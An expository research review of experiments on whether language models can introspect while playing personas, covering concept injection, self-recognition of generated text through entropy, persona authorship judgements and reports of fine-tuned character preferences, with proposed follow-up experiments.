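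It is not clear why the signal fades. Post-training may discourage claims to unusual abilities, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned from its pretraining text that AI assistants cannot introspect. If so, a human character such as a Victorian doctor, who has no reason to doubt that he has thoughts, might report more injected concepts than the Assistant does.

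The signal may not be introspective. Injections barely changed the model's answers to questions with a clear yes or no answer, but they shifted its answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about injections did. The model could pick out some of the injected concepts from a list of nine, at least in its middle layers, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the concept persists, without the model recognising it as an intrusion. They have not tested whether the signal distinguishes injections from changes to the prompt, which models failed to do in experiments by Singh and colleagues.

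### Whose thought does the model report?

A character who says "yes, I detect a thought" should be reporting on itself. Lederman and Mahowald tested whether the default Assistant does this by asking it about another model instead. They showed Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B a transcript in which a researcher tells another AI model about the experiment, and asked whether that model had received an injection. They still injected the concept into the model reading the transcript. That model had no evidence about the other one, so the right answer was no.

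For injections at many layers, the models reported an injection in the other model about as often as in themselves. At some early layers, however, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access, in which the model detects its own internal state rather than inferring an injection from the text.

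Lederman and Mahowald later lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about another model came with a long transcript, while the original question was short. When they asked about Qwen itself in the same long format, changing "another AI model" to "yourself", detection at the early layers was low again, so the length of the prompt seemed to explain the gap. They then wrote a short version in which Qwen had to detect thoughts in "Chat", a separate speaker with its own role in the conversation. Qwen reported many more injections in Chat than it had in the other model with the long transcript, though often still significantly fewer than in itself. This remaining gap supports direct access, but they are wary of it because the results change so much with the wording and the "Chat" role is unfamiliar to the model.

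These experiments change whom the question is about but keep the same speaker. A persona prompt changes the speaker, and a good persona experiment would vary both. Suppose a model speaking as a pirate reports an injected thought in 40% of trials when asked about himself, and in 38% when asked about another language model. This would suggest that the network detected a disturbance, but it would be little evidence that the pirate locates it in himself. If the second figure were 5%, the case that he has access to his own state would be much stronger, provided the two prompts were equally long.

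### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have injected concepts into a model while it played a full persona. *Probing LLM Introspection and Internal Signals in Historical Role-Play*, by Smodiš and Gross, is the closest work on role-play, but it is a plan with no injections and no results yet. A model will narrate a game about the case of the philosopher Moritz Schlick and label the motive behind each option it offers the player. The same model and several others will then label the options without seeing the narrator's labels. Smodiš and Gross warn that a match between the narrator's labels and those the same model gives later would not be evidence of introspective access.

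The missing experiment would not be hard to run on Gemma. Researchers would have the model answer as the pirate and as the Assistant, both in the Assistant's turn, with and without injections, over a range of layers and strengths. They would check the model's position on the Assistant Axis to confirm that it had left its default role, and they could also record the gates and the middle layers. If the pirate reported fewer injections but the evidence carriers still suppressed the gates as usual, the change of character would have made him less willing to report injections. If the gates no longer responded, it would have disrupted the detection mechanism.

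The result could depend on which concepts are injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63, including irony. In one trial with irony injected, Gemma denied having any injected thought, then said it felt a bit like a character in a philosophical joke. The concept had influenced the reply, but apparently as a natural continuation of the conversation. A model speaking as a pirate might fail to notice an injected concept of the ocean for the same reason, while a spreadsheet would stand out. Researchers would need to test some concepts that suit the pirate, some that suit the Assistant and some that suit neither, or they might mistake a pirate's ordinary interest in the sea for a failure of introspection.

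## Does a persona recognise its own writing?

Researchers have already tested whether full personas can recognise their own writing, another ability that looks introspective. A model writes something in one conversation and is asked in a new one whether it wrote the text. It remembers nothing of the first conversation, so *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution". The model can use only the text and whatever information it has about how it would have written. Two linked studies from 2026 look for that information in the model's uncertainty about each next word.

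### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible token v, and using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, about 0.33 nats when it gives one token 90% probability and another 10%, and about 0.69 nats when it gives two tokens 50% each.

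Surprise depends on which token actually comes next:

S = −log p(token)

In the 90/10 example, the likelier token has a surprise of 0.11 nats and the other has 2.30. When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities, which here is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.33 nats. Other writers often pick tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, so its average surprise on their text tends to be higher.

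### Reading one's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five post-trained models from different developers answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all five sets of answers in the Assistant's turn, as if it had written them, while the researchers recorded its entropy at every token. All five models had their lowest average entropy on their own answers. If one model wrote more predictable prose, all five should have been most certain when reading that model's answers.

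Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others' even when they appeared in the user's turn or without a chat template, but the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no advantage on their own text, while those with about 70 billion had an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it was reading answers written by the post-trained version rather than its own. OLMo 3 32B provides a fairer test because each training checkpoint read text it had generated itself. The base model again showed no advantage. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only in the Assistant's turn, and elsewhere the model was less certain about its own text than about other models' text. DPO extended the advantage to all three formats, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable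 answers increased it. Recognition of this kind therefore starts one training stage earlier than the detection of injected concepts did in the same model family.

Part of the explanation may be quite simple. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with entropy H, added one token with surprise S, and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

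The slope a was similar in the base and post-trained models, so both became less certain after a token that was more surprising than expected. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the activations towards the model's internal representation of high surprise also raised its entropy. A model reading its own text encounters few surprising tokens and so becomes more certain as it goes, which doesn't require it to represent the text as its own.

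### The same comparison in other roles

G. and Lindsey repeated the five-model comparison twice, first with every model prompted to be a pirate and then with every model prompted to be a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's pirate presumably sounds much like Qwen's, so a shared pirate style cannot explain why each model is most certain about its own version. This is some of the best evidence so far that a self-related signal persists when a model changes character.

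They also had Llama 3.1 70B write text under eight personas, including the default Assistant, and read each persona's text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the default Assistant read its own writing, slightly higher when another persona read its own, and higher still when the writing and reading personas differed. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

The advantage of matched personas is weak evidence for the speaker hypothesis, because a prompt containing the word "pirate" makes pirate text easier for any reader to predict. The Assistant's extra advantage fits the Assistant hypothesis better. But G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity contributes to this advantage, since post-training gives the network far more practice with the Assistant's text than with anyone else's.

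### Saying so is a different matter

A model might be unable to report that its predictions have low entropy. G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports by prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's reply for it. They told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance they had prefilled its reply. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started the reply with "Haggis is". After finishing the answer, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled the opening.

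The model could often tell whether it had written the opening of its answer or the opening had been prefilled, apparently by comparing the opening with what it had been going to say. The researchers replaced the network's stored results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, so that a prefilled opening about haggis matched the stored intention. In the five topics where the model had reliably detected prefilling, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite replacement made the model deny writing openings it had written, in all eight topics tried.

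The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into a part along the representations of entropy and surprise and a remainder. The remainder reproduced the whole effect, while the part along entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged.

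Lindsey had proposed a similar check of intentions against output in Claude as a possible explanation of self-recognition. Newer models also catch some prefills in a way that doesn't require access to their intentions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that a mismatch in style strongly affects whether models flag a prefill. So a pirate persona's low entropy on his own text doesn't show whether he can report having written it. G. and Lindsey tried the explicit test only with the default Assistant.

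### Which texts will a pirate claim?

Asvin G. put the question to the personas directly in a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. Llama 3.1 70B summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each, as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. In new conversations, the same network judged the summaries under 23 personas, the 22 characters plus the default Assistant. It had to choose between "Me" and "Someone else". The results form a matrix with one row for each evaluator e and one column for each generator g:

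Ev(g; e) = probability that the model, speaking as e, answers "Me" about text it wrote as g

The average was 0.78 when the same character generated and evaluated the text. Each character claimed its own texts at least as readily as any other character claimed them. The characters fell into two clusters, often claiming text from others in their own cluster and almost never from the other cluster. One cluster contained the default Assistant, the librarian, the professor, the robot and, less predictably, the alien and the teenager. The other contained more theatrical characters, such as the poet, the pirate, the dragon and the wizard.

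The theatrical characters claimed each other's summaries at very different rates. The pirate claimed the dragon's with a probability of 97% (Ev(dragon; pirate) = 0.97), while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30% (Ev(pirate; dragon) = 0.30). The dragon claims its own summaries at least as readily as the pirate claims them, so its rate for its own text must be at least 97%. The dragon therefore separates its own summaries from the pirate's by at least 67 percentage points. The pirate can separate his own from the dragon's by at most 3 points, because he claims nearly all of the dragon's. As in concept injection, a high rate of correct claims is hard to interpret without the rate of false ones.

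Whether the pirate's claims are false depends on what "me" refers to. One network wrote all 22 sets of summaries, so if "me" is the network, the pirate is right to claim the dragon's text and the Assistant is wrong to disown the pirate's. The model's answers follow the character in the prompt, or at least the type of character, as one would expect if "you" refers to the speaker, so the model evidently does not answer as the network. This finding concerns how the model interprets the question, and it would hold even if no character had any special access to itself.

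The matrix has no column for the Assistant's own summaries, so it cannot show whether the pirate persona would claim them. In a separate test at ordinary sampling temperatures, the default Assistant claimed its own summaries at a rate of 0.85 to 0.88, which is above the average for the other characters but below the dragon's rate.

### Why the Assistant disowns the pirate

The default Assistant claimed the librarian's text with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. To explain the difference, G. calculated an entropy gap for each persona p:

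ΔH(p) = H_Assistant(text by p) − H_p(text by p)

The subscript names the persona in the prompt while the network reads the text. A large gap means the text leaves the Assistant much less certain than it leaves its author. G. also measured how far each persona prompt moved the network's average activations at layer 5 of 80 from the Assistant's.

Across the 22 characters, the Assistant's claims fell as this distance grew (r = −0.88) and as the entropy gap grew (r = −0.81). Distance and entropy gap rose together (r = +0.66). All three plausibly reflect how unusual the character is. "You are a librarian" hardly changes how the network writes, so the result is familiar to the Assistant, which claims it as its own. "You are a pirate" changes the activations and the prose a lot, so the Assistant, which expects ordinary prose, is often unsure what comes next. The network could produce this pattern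 without using the distance at all. Someone who had never seen its activations could also have guessed that a pirate writes less like an AI assistant than a librarian does.

Low entropy cannot be the only cue. The network has memorised texts such as the Declaration of Independence and reads them with very little uncertainty, yet the Assistant correctly said it had not written them. It also claimed summaries written by the base model. It had not written these in any role, but it might have. So the Assistant's "Me" seems to mean something closer to "this is how I write" than "I wrote this".

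### Judging against the Assistant

If the Assistant disowns text that its author finds much easier to predict, other characters might do the same. The corresponding formula for any evaluator e compares its entropy with that of the author g:

H_e(text by g) − H_g(text by g)

This worked for characters close to the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian. For the pirate, the dragon and others far from the Assistant, it had almost no predictive value. A different comparison predicted their claims better:

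H_Assistant(text by g) − H_e(text by g)

The formula measures how much more certain the evaluator is about a text than the Assistant would be, and no longer includes the author's entropy. A theatrical character seems to claim a text as its own when it can predict the text much more easily than the Assistant can, regardless of who wrote it.

The pirate and the dragon show how this could produce lopsided claims. The entropies below are in nats, and all values are invented except the measured ones in the last row.

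| | Pirate judges dragon's text | Dragon judges pirate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the Assistant | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy of the evaluator | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Entropy of the author | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Evaluator minus author | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Assistant minus evaluator | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Measured claim rate | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Comparing each evaluator with the author gives 0.4 in both cases, which predicts that the pirate and the dragon will claim each other's text equally. Comparing each evaluator with the Assistant gives the pirate a large advantage on the dragon's text and the dragon almost none on the pirate's text, which matches the direction of the measured difference.

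G. tested whether other characters would serve as well as the Assistant in this formula by substituting each of the 22 others in turn and ranking all 23 candidates by how strongly the resulting measure correlated with each evaluator's claims. For the eight evaluators furthest from the Assistant, the Assistant was among the best three references in seven cases, and no other candidate did as well overall. For evaluators close to the Assistant, such as the librarian, it ranked only 15th to 22nd, probably because their entropy is so similar to the Assistant's that subtracting one from the other leaves little but noise.

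When G. used the base model, the network as it was before post-training, as the reference, it ranked only 11th to 19th for the Assistant-like evaluators. This is evidence against the idea that these characters judge text against the base model, which would fit the simulator view. The theatrical characters appear to measure themselves against the Assistant, but no one has found a comparable reference for the Assistant itself.

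### A Bayesian account and its difficulties

G. suggests, as speculation, that the network carries out an implicit form of Bayesian inference. It starts with some belief about which character it is, and each piece of text shifts the odds:

odds that e wrote it = prior odds × q_e(text) / q_Assistant(text)

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the whole text under a given prompt. Why would a pirate judging the dragon's text compare himself with the Assistant and not with a dragon? The proposed answer is that the prompt describes only the pirate, and the network can recover the Assistant by removing the change that the prompt made, since every persona is a displacement from the Assistant in activation space.

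The last step is the least convincing. Researchers construct persona vectors by subtracting the Assistant's activations, but they could have subtracted the librarian's, which would make every persona a displacement from the librarian. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant is at one edge of the personas' main direction of variation, but this doesn't show that the network performs the subtraction when it judges authorship. Entropy is also only a stand-in for the likelihoods in the formula, because it measures how uncertain the reader was about the next token, regardless of which token came next.

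The supporting evidence is also limited because the whole matrix comes from one network and the case for the Assistant as reference rests on correlations. To test whether the pattern generalises, G. left out one evaluator at a time, used its distance from the Assistant to choose which entropy measure to apply, and predicted its claims from the remaining data. The predictions correlated with the real claims at +0.47 on average, so the method clearly has some predictive power, but it leaves most of the variation in characters' claims unexplained.

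There is some causal evidence that entropy affects these judgements, though only for the default Assistant. G. steered the network along a direction associated with entropy while it judged whether it had written each of 40 summaries, 20 of its own and 20 by people. Steering the tokens before the summary towards low entropy raised its claims to have written the human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. But strong steering of the summary itself, towards either high or low entropy, made the network deny writing its own summaries. If the network simply claimed any text it read with low entropy, steering the summary towards low entropy should have increased its claims. It may be using a running estimate of uncertainty built up over the preceding context, or several cues at once.

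Calling the Assistant "privileged" can also suggest more than these results support. The 2026 post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* lists many ways in which a network might treat the Assistant differently, from unusually concentrated probabilities to dedicated internal mechanisms, and concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to decide. Lower entropy on the Assistant's text is an example of the first kind, and a network could have it without the Assistant knowing anything about itself that the pirate doesn't.

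### Is recognising a style introspection?

An outsider can often identify an author from style alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, and it was 97.1% accurate on new texts. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so word choice carried much of the information. The classifier had no access to any model's activations. A model might likewise recognise its own text because it has learned what its writing looks like.

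Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), whose method G. adapted, tried to test whether a model can recognise its own style or only tell two styles apart. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, they report that the post-trained model, shown one text at a time, distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy, depending on the source, while the base model was at chance. They infer that post-training gave the model experience of its own outputs. The model's texts tended to be longer, which explained part of its apparent skill. When all texts were trimmed to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other AI assistants.

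Larger models do not necessarily do better at that harder comparison. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, and the models' reasoning suggests that they associate good writing with those families. Llama's success in G.'s study may therefore depend on the contrast between an assistant's summary and a pirate's, which are much easier to tell apart than summaries by two assistants.

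G. also found signs that Llama uses some of the same internal features to recognise famous human authors as to recognise itself. If so, "Did I write this?" may be an ordinary question about authorship in which the model is one of the candidates. Under Comșa and Shanahan's thin standard, a pirate who recognised his habits from his prose might just count as introspecting, provided he was reporting a current disposition and not only who wrote a sentence. Song and colleagues would require him to do this better than an outsider could, and nobody has made that comparison for the matrix.

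Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so success at the task did not require access to the activations. A classifier trained on the 22 characters' summaries might reproduce much of the authorship matrix in the same way. Even if it could not, success based on entropy would not require a second-order representation.

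The pirate comparison across five networks could be used to test for privileged access, because it holds the character's style roughly constant. An experimenter could show Llama, speaking as a pirate, one summary by its own pirate and one of equal length by Qwen's, and ask which it wrote. Qwen, also speaking as a pirate and trained on the same number of labelled examples, would try to pick out Llama's summary. The test would then be repeated with Qwen's summary as the target. If each network picked out its own pirate's text more accurately than the other network did, each would have information about its own pirate that the other lacked. The entropy results suggest that this information exists, but the pirate may still be unable to give the right answer, because explicit reports of prefilled text make no use of entropy.

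## Can a model report preferences it learned for a single character?

When a persona prompt describes a character's preferences, the model can report them by repeating the prompt. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented this by teaching GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the preferences of 100 characters entirely through examples of choices. They then asked the models how much weight each character gave to each feature of the options. Neither the prompts nor the training examples stated these weights.

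### Macbeth buys a condo

Each character shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators, and the two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. They put the attributes on a common scale and gave each option a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

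Here w is the character's weight for an attribute and x is the option's value on it. The character always prefers the option with the higher score. In this invented example, 0 is the lowest value in an attribute's range and 1 is the highest.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | +20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Natural light | +80 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
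| Quiet | +10 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Walkability | −30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score | | −29 | +21 |

Most buyers would probably take condo A, which is bigger and quieter, but this Macbeth takes B because he dislikes space and cares a lot about light.

The training data contained 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. A model might learn the weights imperfectly, so the researchers also measured the weights it actually used. They had each fine-tuned model make 50 new choices for every character and fitted a logistic regression:

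log [P(A) / P(B)] = constant + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

P(A) is the probability of choosing condo A, and d is A's value on an attribute minus B's (+0.6 for size in the example). The regression finds the coefficients β that best fit the model's choices. If the model keeps picking the smaller condo when the other attributes favour neither, size gets a negative coefficient. The weights recovered this way correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

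### What the models reported

In new conversations, the models saw two options and had to state the five weights without stating a choice. They could not see any earlier choices from which to infer the weights. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared the averages with the weights recovered from choices.

| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
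| The same models without that fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned models, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned models, for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense doesn't help much in guessing random weights, since Macbeth is as likely to dislike natural light as to like it. But fine-tuning doesn't completely replace a model's old preferences, and a model might guess the part that remains. The second row tests this by comparing the untuned models' reports with the fine-tuned models' weights. The correlations are close to zero, so guessing explains very little of the fine-tuned models' success.

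The reports were still far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29% of the variation in GPT-4o's weights. To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves. The resulting correlations of about 0.75 are close to the highest that researchers have found in people, about 0.80.

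Training the models on some characters' reports also improved their reports for other characters, so they don't have to learn the skill separately for each one. This counts somewhat against a version of the speaker hypothesis in which every character has its own means of access. It is consistent with a shared ability that any character might use, although part of the improvement may come from learning how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

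The new characters in the last two rows had no trained preferences. A model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would like had to rely on what it had already learned about him. Its reports about these characters also became more accurate, so the training affected more than the preferences the researchers had instilled. But this is weak evidence of privileged access, because common sense could guide both the choice of cereal and the report. Another model that had learned similar things about Jean Valjean might have described the choices equally well, but the study did not test one.

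### Choices first, reports later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internals they could examine. They left the original parameters of several Qwen3 models unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the layers, on the choices of 100 characters. They measured how well each model's choices correlated with the intended preference weights, and how well its reports correlated with its choices, which they call faithfulness.

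| Qwen3-32B | Choices match intended weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose as Macbeth would long before it could describe how it chose. Nobody trained it to give reports, so its reports improved later because of further training on choices. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, at around 0.9, but their reports never became as good. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, faithfulness ended below zero, meaning the reports tended to describe the opposite of the preferences the models showed in their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

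Gemma 4 31B didn't show this delay. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, depending on the training settings. In Qwen3-32B, the delay largely disappeared when the model could reason before answering, although its training had never included reasoning. While reasoning, the model could write out imaginary choices and infer Macbeth's weights from them, much as an outsider would. Its better reports at the early checkpoint therefore don't show that it had direct access to the weights then.

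### Where the network keeps the preferences

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters layer by layer, both from the first layer upwards and from the last layer downwards, and recorded when the choices and reports stopped matching the intended weights. In the later checkpoint, this happened five or six layers nearer the start of the 64-layer network. They suggest that a network can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for its existing mechanisms for verbal description to use. A preference that appears in later layers can still affect the choice between A and B, but too late for the network to describe it.

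If this is right, forcing a network to store preferences in its early layers should improve its reports. Qwen3-14B reports its preferences badly when all 40 of its layers have adapters. When Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more faithful. Adapters restricted to the later layers gave reports with a faithfulness of about zero or less, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement.

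The researchers then asked whether they could tell a faithful model from an unfaithful one without reading its reports. They took new characters and trained two small adapters for each, one on top of the early checkpoint and one on top of the later one, with the same data. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the choice and to the report, by turning the whole adapter up gradually from off to fully on and tracing the change in the output back to its parts. This gives a list of contributions to the choice, c, and a list of contributions to the report, r. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

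similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

The similarity between the two tasks, choosing and reporting, is 1 if they use the same components in the same proportions and about 0 if their use of components is unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

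These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with a direct intervention. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect. Choosing and reporting therefore seem to share more machinery in models that report accurately.

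Every faithful adapter in the comparison used the later checkpoint, so the extra training of the underlying network might have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Characters with more faithful reports had higher similarity, but the relation was weak (r = 0.197, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The scores of faithful and unfaithful models also overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model.

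### Is Macbeth the one reporting?

The prompts leave it unclear whether these results show Macbeth reporting his own preferences. The system prompt in both studies reads, "Your job is to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters." This addresses someone who decides for others, presumably the Assistant. The user's message then puts the model in the role, as in "Imagine you are Jason Bourne. Which central vacuum system would you prefer?" To get a report, the user's message also asks "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions". That "you" could mean Bourne or the Assistant choosing on his behalf.

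The reply also doesn't show whether the model took on the role, because it contains only attribute names and numbers. A pirate's accent or a Victorian doctor's vocabulary would at least suggest that it had. Neither study measured how far the model had moved from its default character, for example by recording its position on the Assistant Axis. A short instruction to imagine being someone, followed by a request for five numbers, may hardly move the model away from that default.

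The characters' names may not matter. Macbeth chooses only between condos, and no other character does, so a network could learn preferences about condos and ignore Macbeth. In an online summary of *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the researchers say they used characters to make the contexts more distinct and to avoid a conflict with post-training, which teaches models to deny having preferences. They later ran similar experiments without characters and got similar results.

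A model can therefore report trained preferences without playing a particular character. This doesn't favour the Assistant hypothesis, because the network and speaker hypotheses also predict success with or without a character. A researcher has to ask the model about one character while it plays another to distinguish the three hypotheses.

### Asking Thor for Macbeth's weights

Neither study did this. Researchers would first have to stop a character's name from indicating the product, for example by training a model on choices in which Macbeth and Thor each buy both condos and refrigerators, with weights drawn separately for each character and product. If the model then chose differently as Macbeth and as Thor when shown the same two condos, it would have learned something about the characters.

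As in the missing test of self-prediction, Macbeth and Thor would then each answer about themselves and about the other, and the Assistant would answer about both. The persona prompts should be full ones, so that Macbeth is clearly speaking as himself. The score for each combination is

R(p, q) = correlation between the weights the model reports for q, speaking as p, and the weights it uses when choosing as q

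Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. measured R(p, q) only where p and q were the same character, if the model was speaking as a character at all. Several results are possible when p and q are different characters.

| Who can report Macbeth's weights | Most direct reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Macbeth, Thor and the Assistant | The network makes the information available in any role | The model has learned facts about Macbeth, as it might about anyone |
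| Only the Assistant | The Assistant has access to the roles it plays, and the roles have none | Full persona prompts may make any numerical report worse |
| Only Macbeth | Each character has access to itself | The model may need to be in the role to retrieve what it learned there |
| Only Macbeth, while Thor gives his own weights instead | The active character's preferences drive every report | Thor may take the question to be about himself |

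Each result needs a baseline, and the one Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used in *Connecting the Dots* would suit this experiment. They taught models several hidden facts at once, each under its own name, and checked how often a model asked about one name gave the right answer for another. The experimenter would likewise compare each report about Macbeth with every other character's preference weights. If the report matched those as well as it matched Macbeth's, the model would be producing plausible numbers that weren't specific to Macbeth.

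If Thor failed to report what Macbeth looks for in a condo, the result would be hard to interpret. Thor has no reason to know, so a model that plays him well might withhold the answer even if the network could supply it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often models respect the limits of a character's knowledge. The prompts contained a fact that the character could not have learned, such as something said out of earshot. Across 11 open models, characters used speech they had not heard 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of the models could say correctly what the character had heard. Five of the six proprietary models rarely used unheard speech.

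The same experiment might therefore give opposite results in two models with the same access. An open model playing Thor might report Macbeth's weights while a proprietary model playing Thor stayed in character. Small details of the prompt could also change the result. In one of Zhang's comparisons, changing the layout of the scene information raised the rate for Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 96 points. The rates may differ for trained preferences, because Zhang's hidden facts were in the prompt and Macbeth's weights would be in the network.

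Two additions would make it easier to interpret Thor's failure to report Macbeth's weights. The researchers could include a plainly stated fact about Macbeth in the training data, such as the colour of his front door, and ask Thor for that too. If Thor gave the colour but not the weights, the model would probably not be withholding the weights just to stay in character. The researchers could also ask Thor to choose condos for Macbeth. If Thor chose correctly but could not report the weights, the model would lack only the ability to describe them in that role. If he chose wrongly too, the model would be unable to use Macbeth's preferences at all when speaking as Thor.

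Another missing comparison, between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, might not require any new training. Both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, so each could serve as the outsider for the other. Neither learned the intended weights perfectly. In GPT-4o, the intended weights leave about 29% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained (1 − 0.84²), though some of this is noise from estimating weights with only 50 choices. If GPT-4o's reports matched its own departures from the intended weights better than GPT-4o-mini's reports did, GPT-4o's reports would be drawing on information about itself beyond what both models had learned about Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

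### Remembering a fact or monitoring a decision?

The reports might have little to do with introspection. While learning to choose condos for Macbeth, a model may also store the fact that Macbeth likes light and dislikes space, and later recall it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this. In their online summary, they call such stored facts "cached self-knowledge" and contrast recalling them with reading off a decision process as it happens.

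*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the general problem. An intervention on a model, such as fine-tuning, can change both its behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Even if the new description is accurate, the model may not have noticed the change, because the intervention may have produced the description by a route that bypasses the state described. Similarly, a person who reads in a psychology book that people judge risks by whatever comes easily to mind can say "I do that too" without ever having noticed themselves doing it.

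Language models can learn and state hidden facts about things other than themselves. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities. No training example gave the city's real name, but afterwards the model could often say that it was in France, and could answer questions about its food. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could write down its definition. Macbeth's preferences are also a hidden function, which takes two condos as input and outputs a letter. A model that states his weights may be reporting hidden facts it learned about the label "Macbeth", as GPT-3.5 did for "City 50337".

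A model can correctly answer a question about itself by using a learned association between a prompt and its answer. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, a kind of question the training had not included. The model became better at naming the assigned words. The paper attributes this to the model learning to link each prompt with its answer and reusing that link when asked about itself.

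Atkinson and colleagues found that in faithful models, choosing and reporting share a good deal of machinery. This weakens one version of the objection, in which a network keeps one copy of Macbeth's preferences for choosing and another for reporting, because the two tasks would then have little machinery in common. The researchers therefore consider these reports grounded in the process that produces the choices. They allow that an adapter that reports accurately but has low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", right for the wrong reasons.

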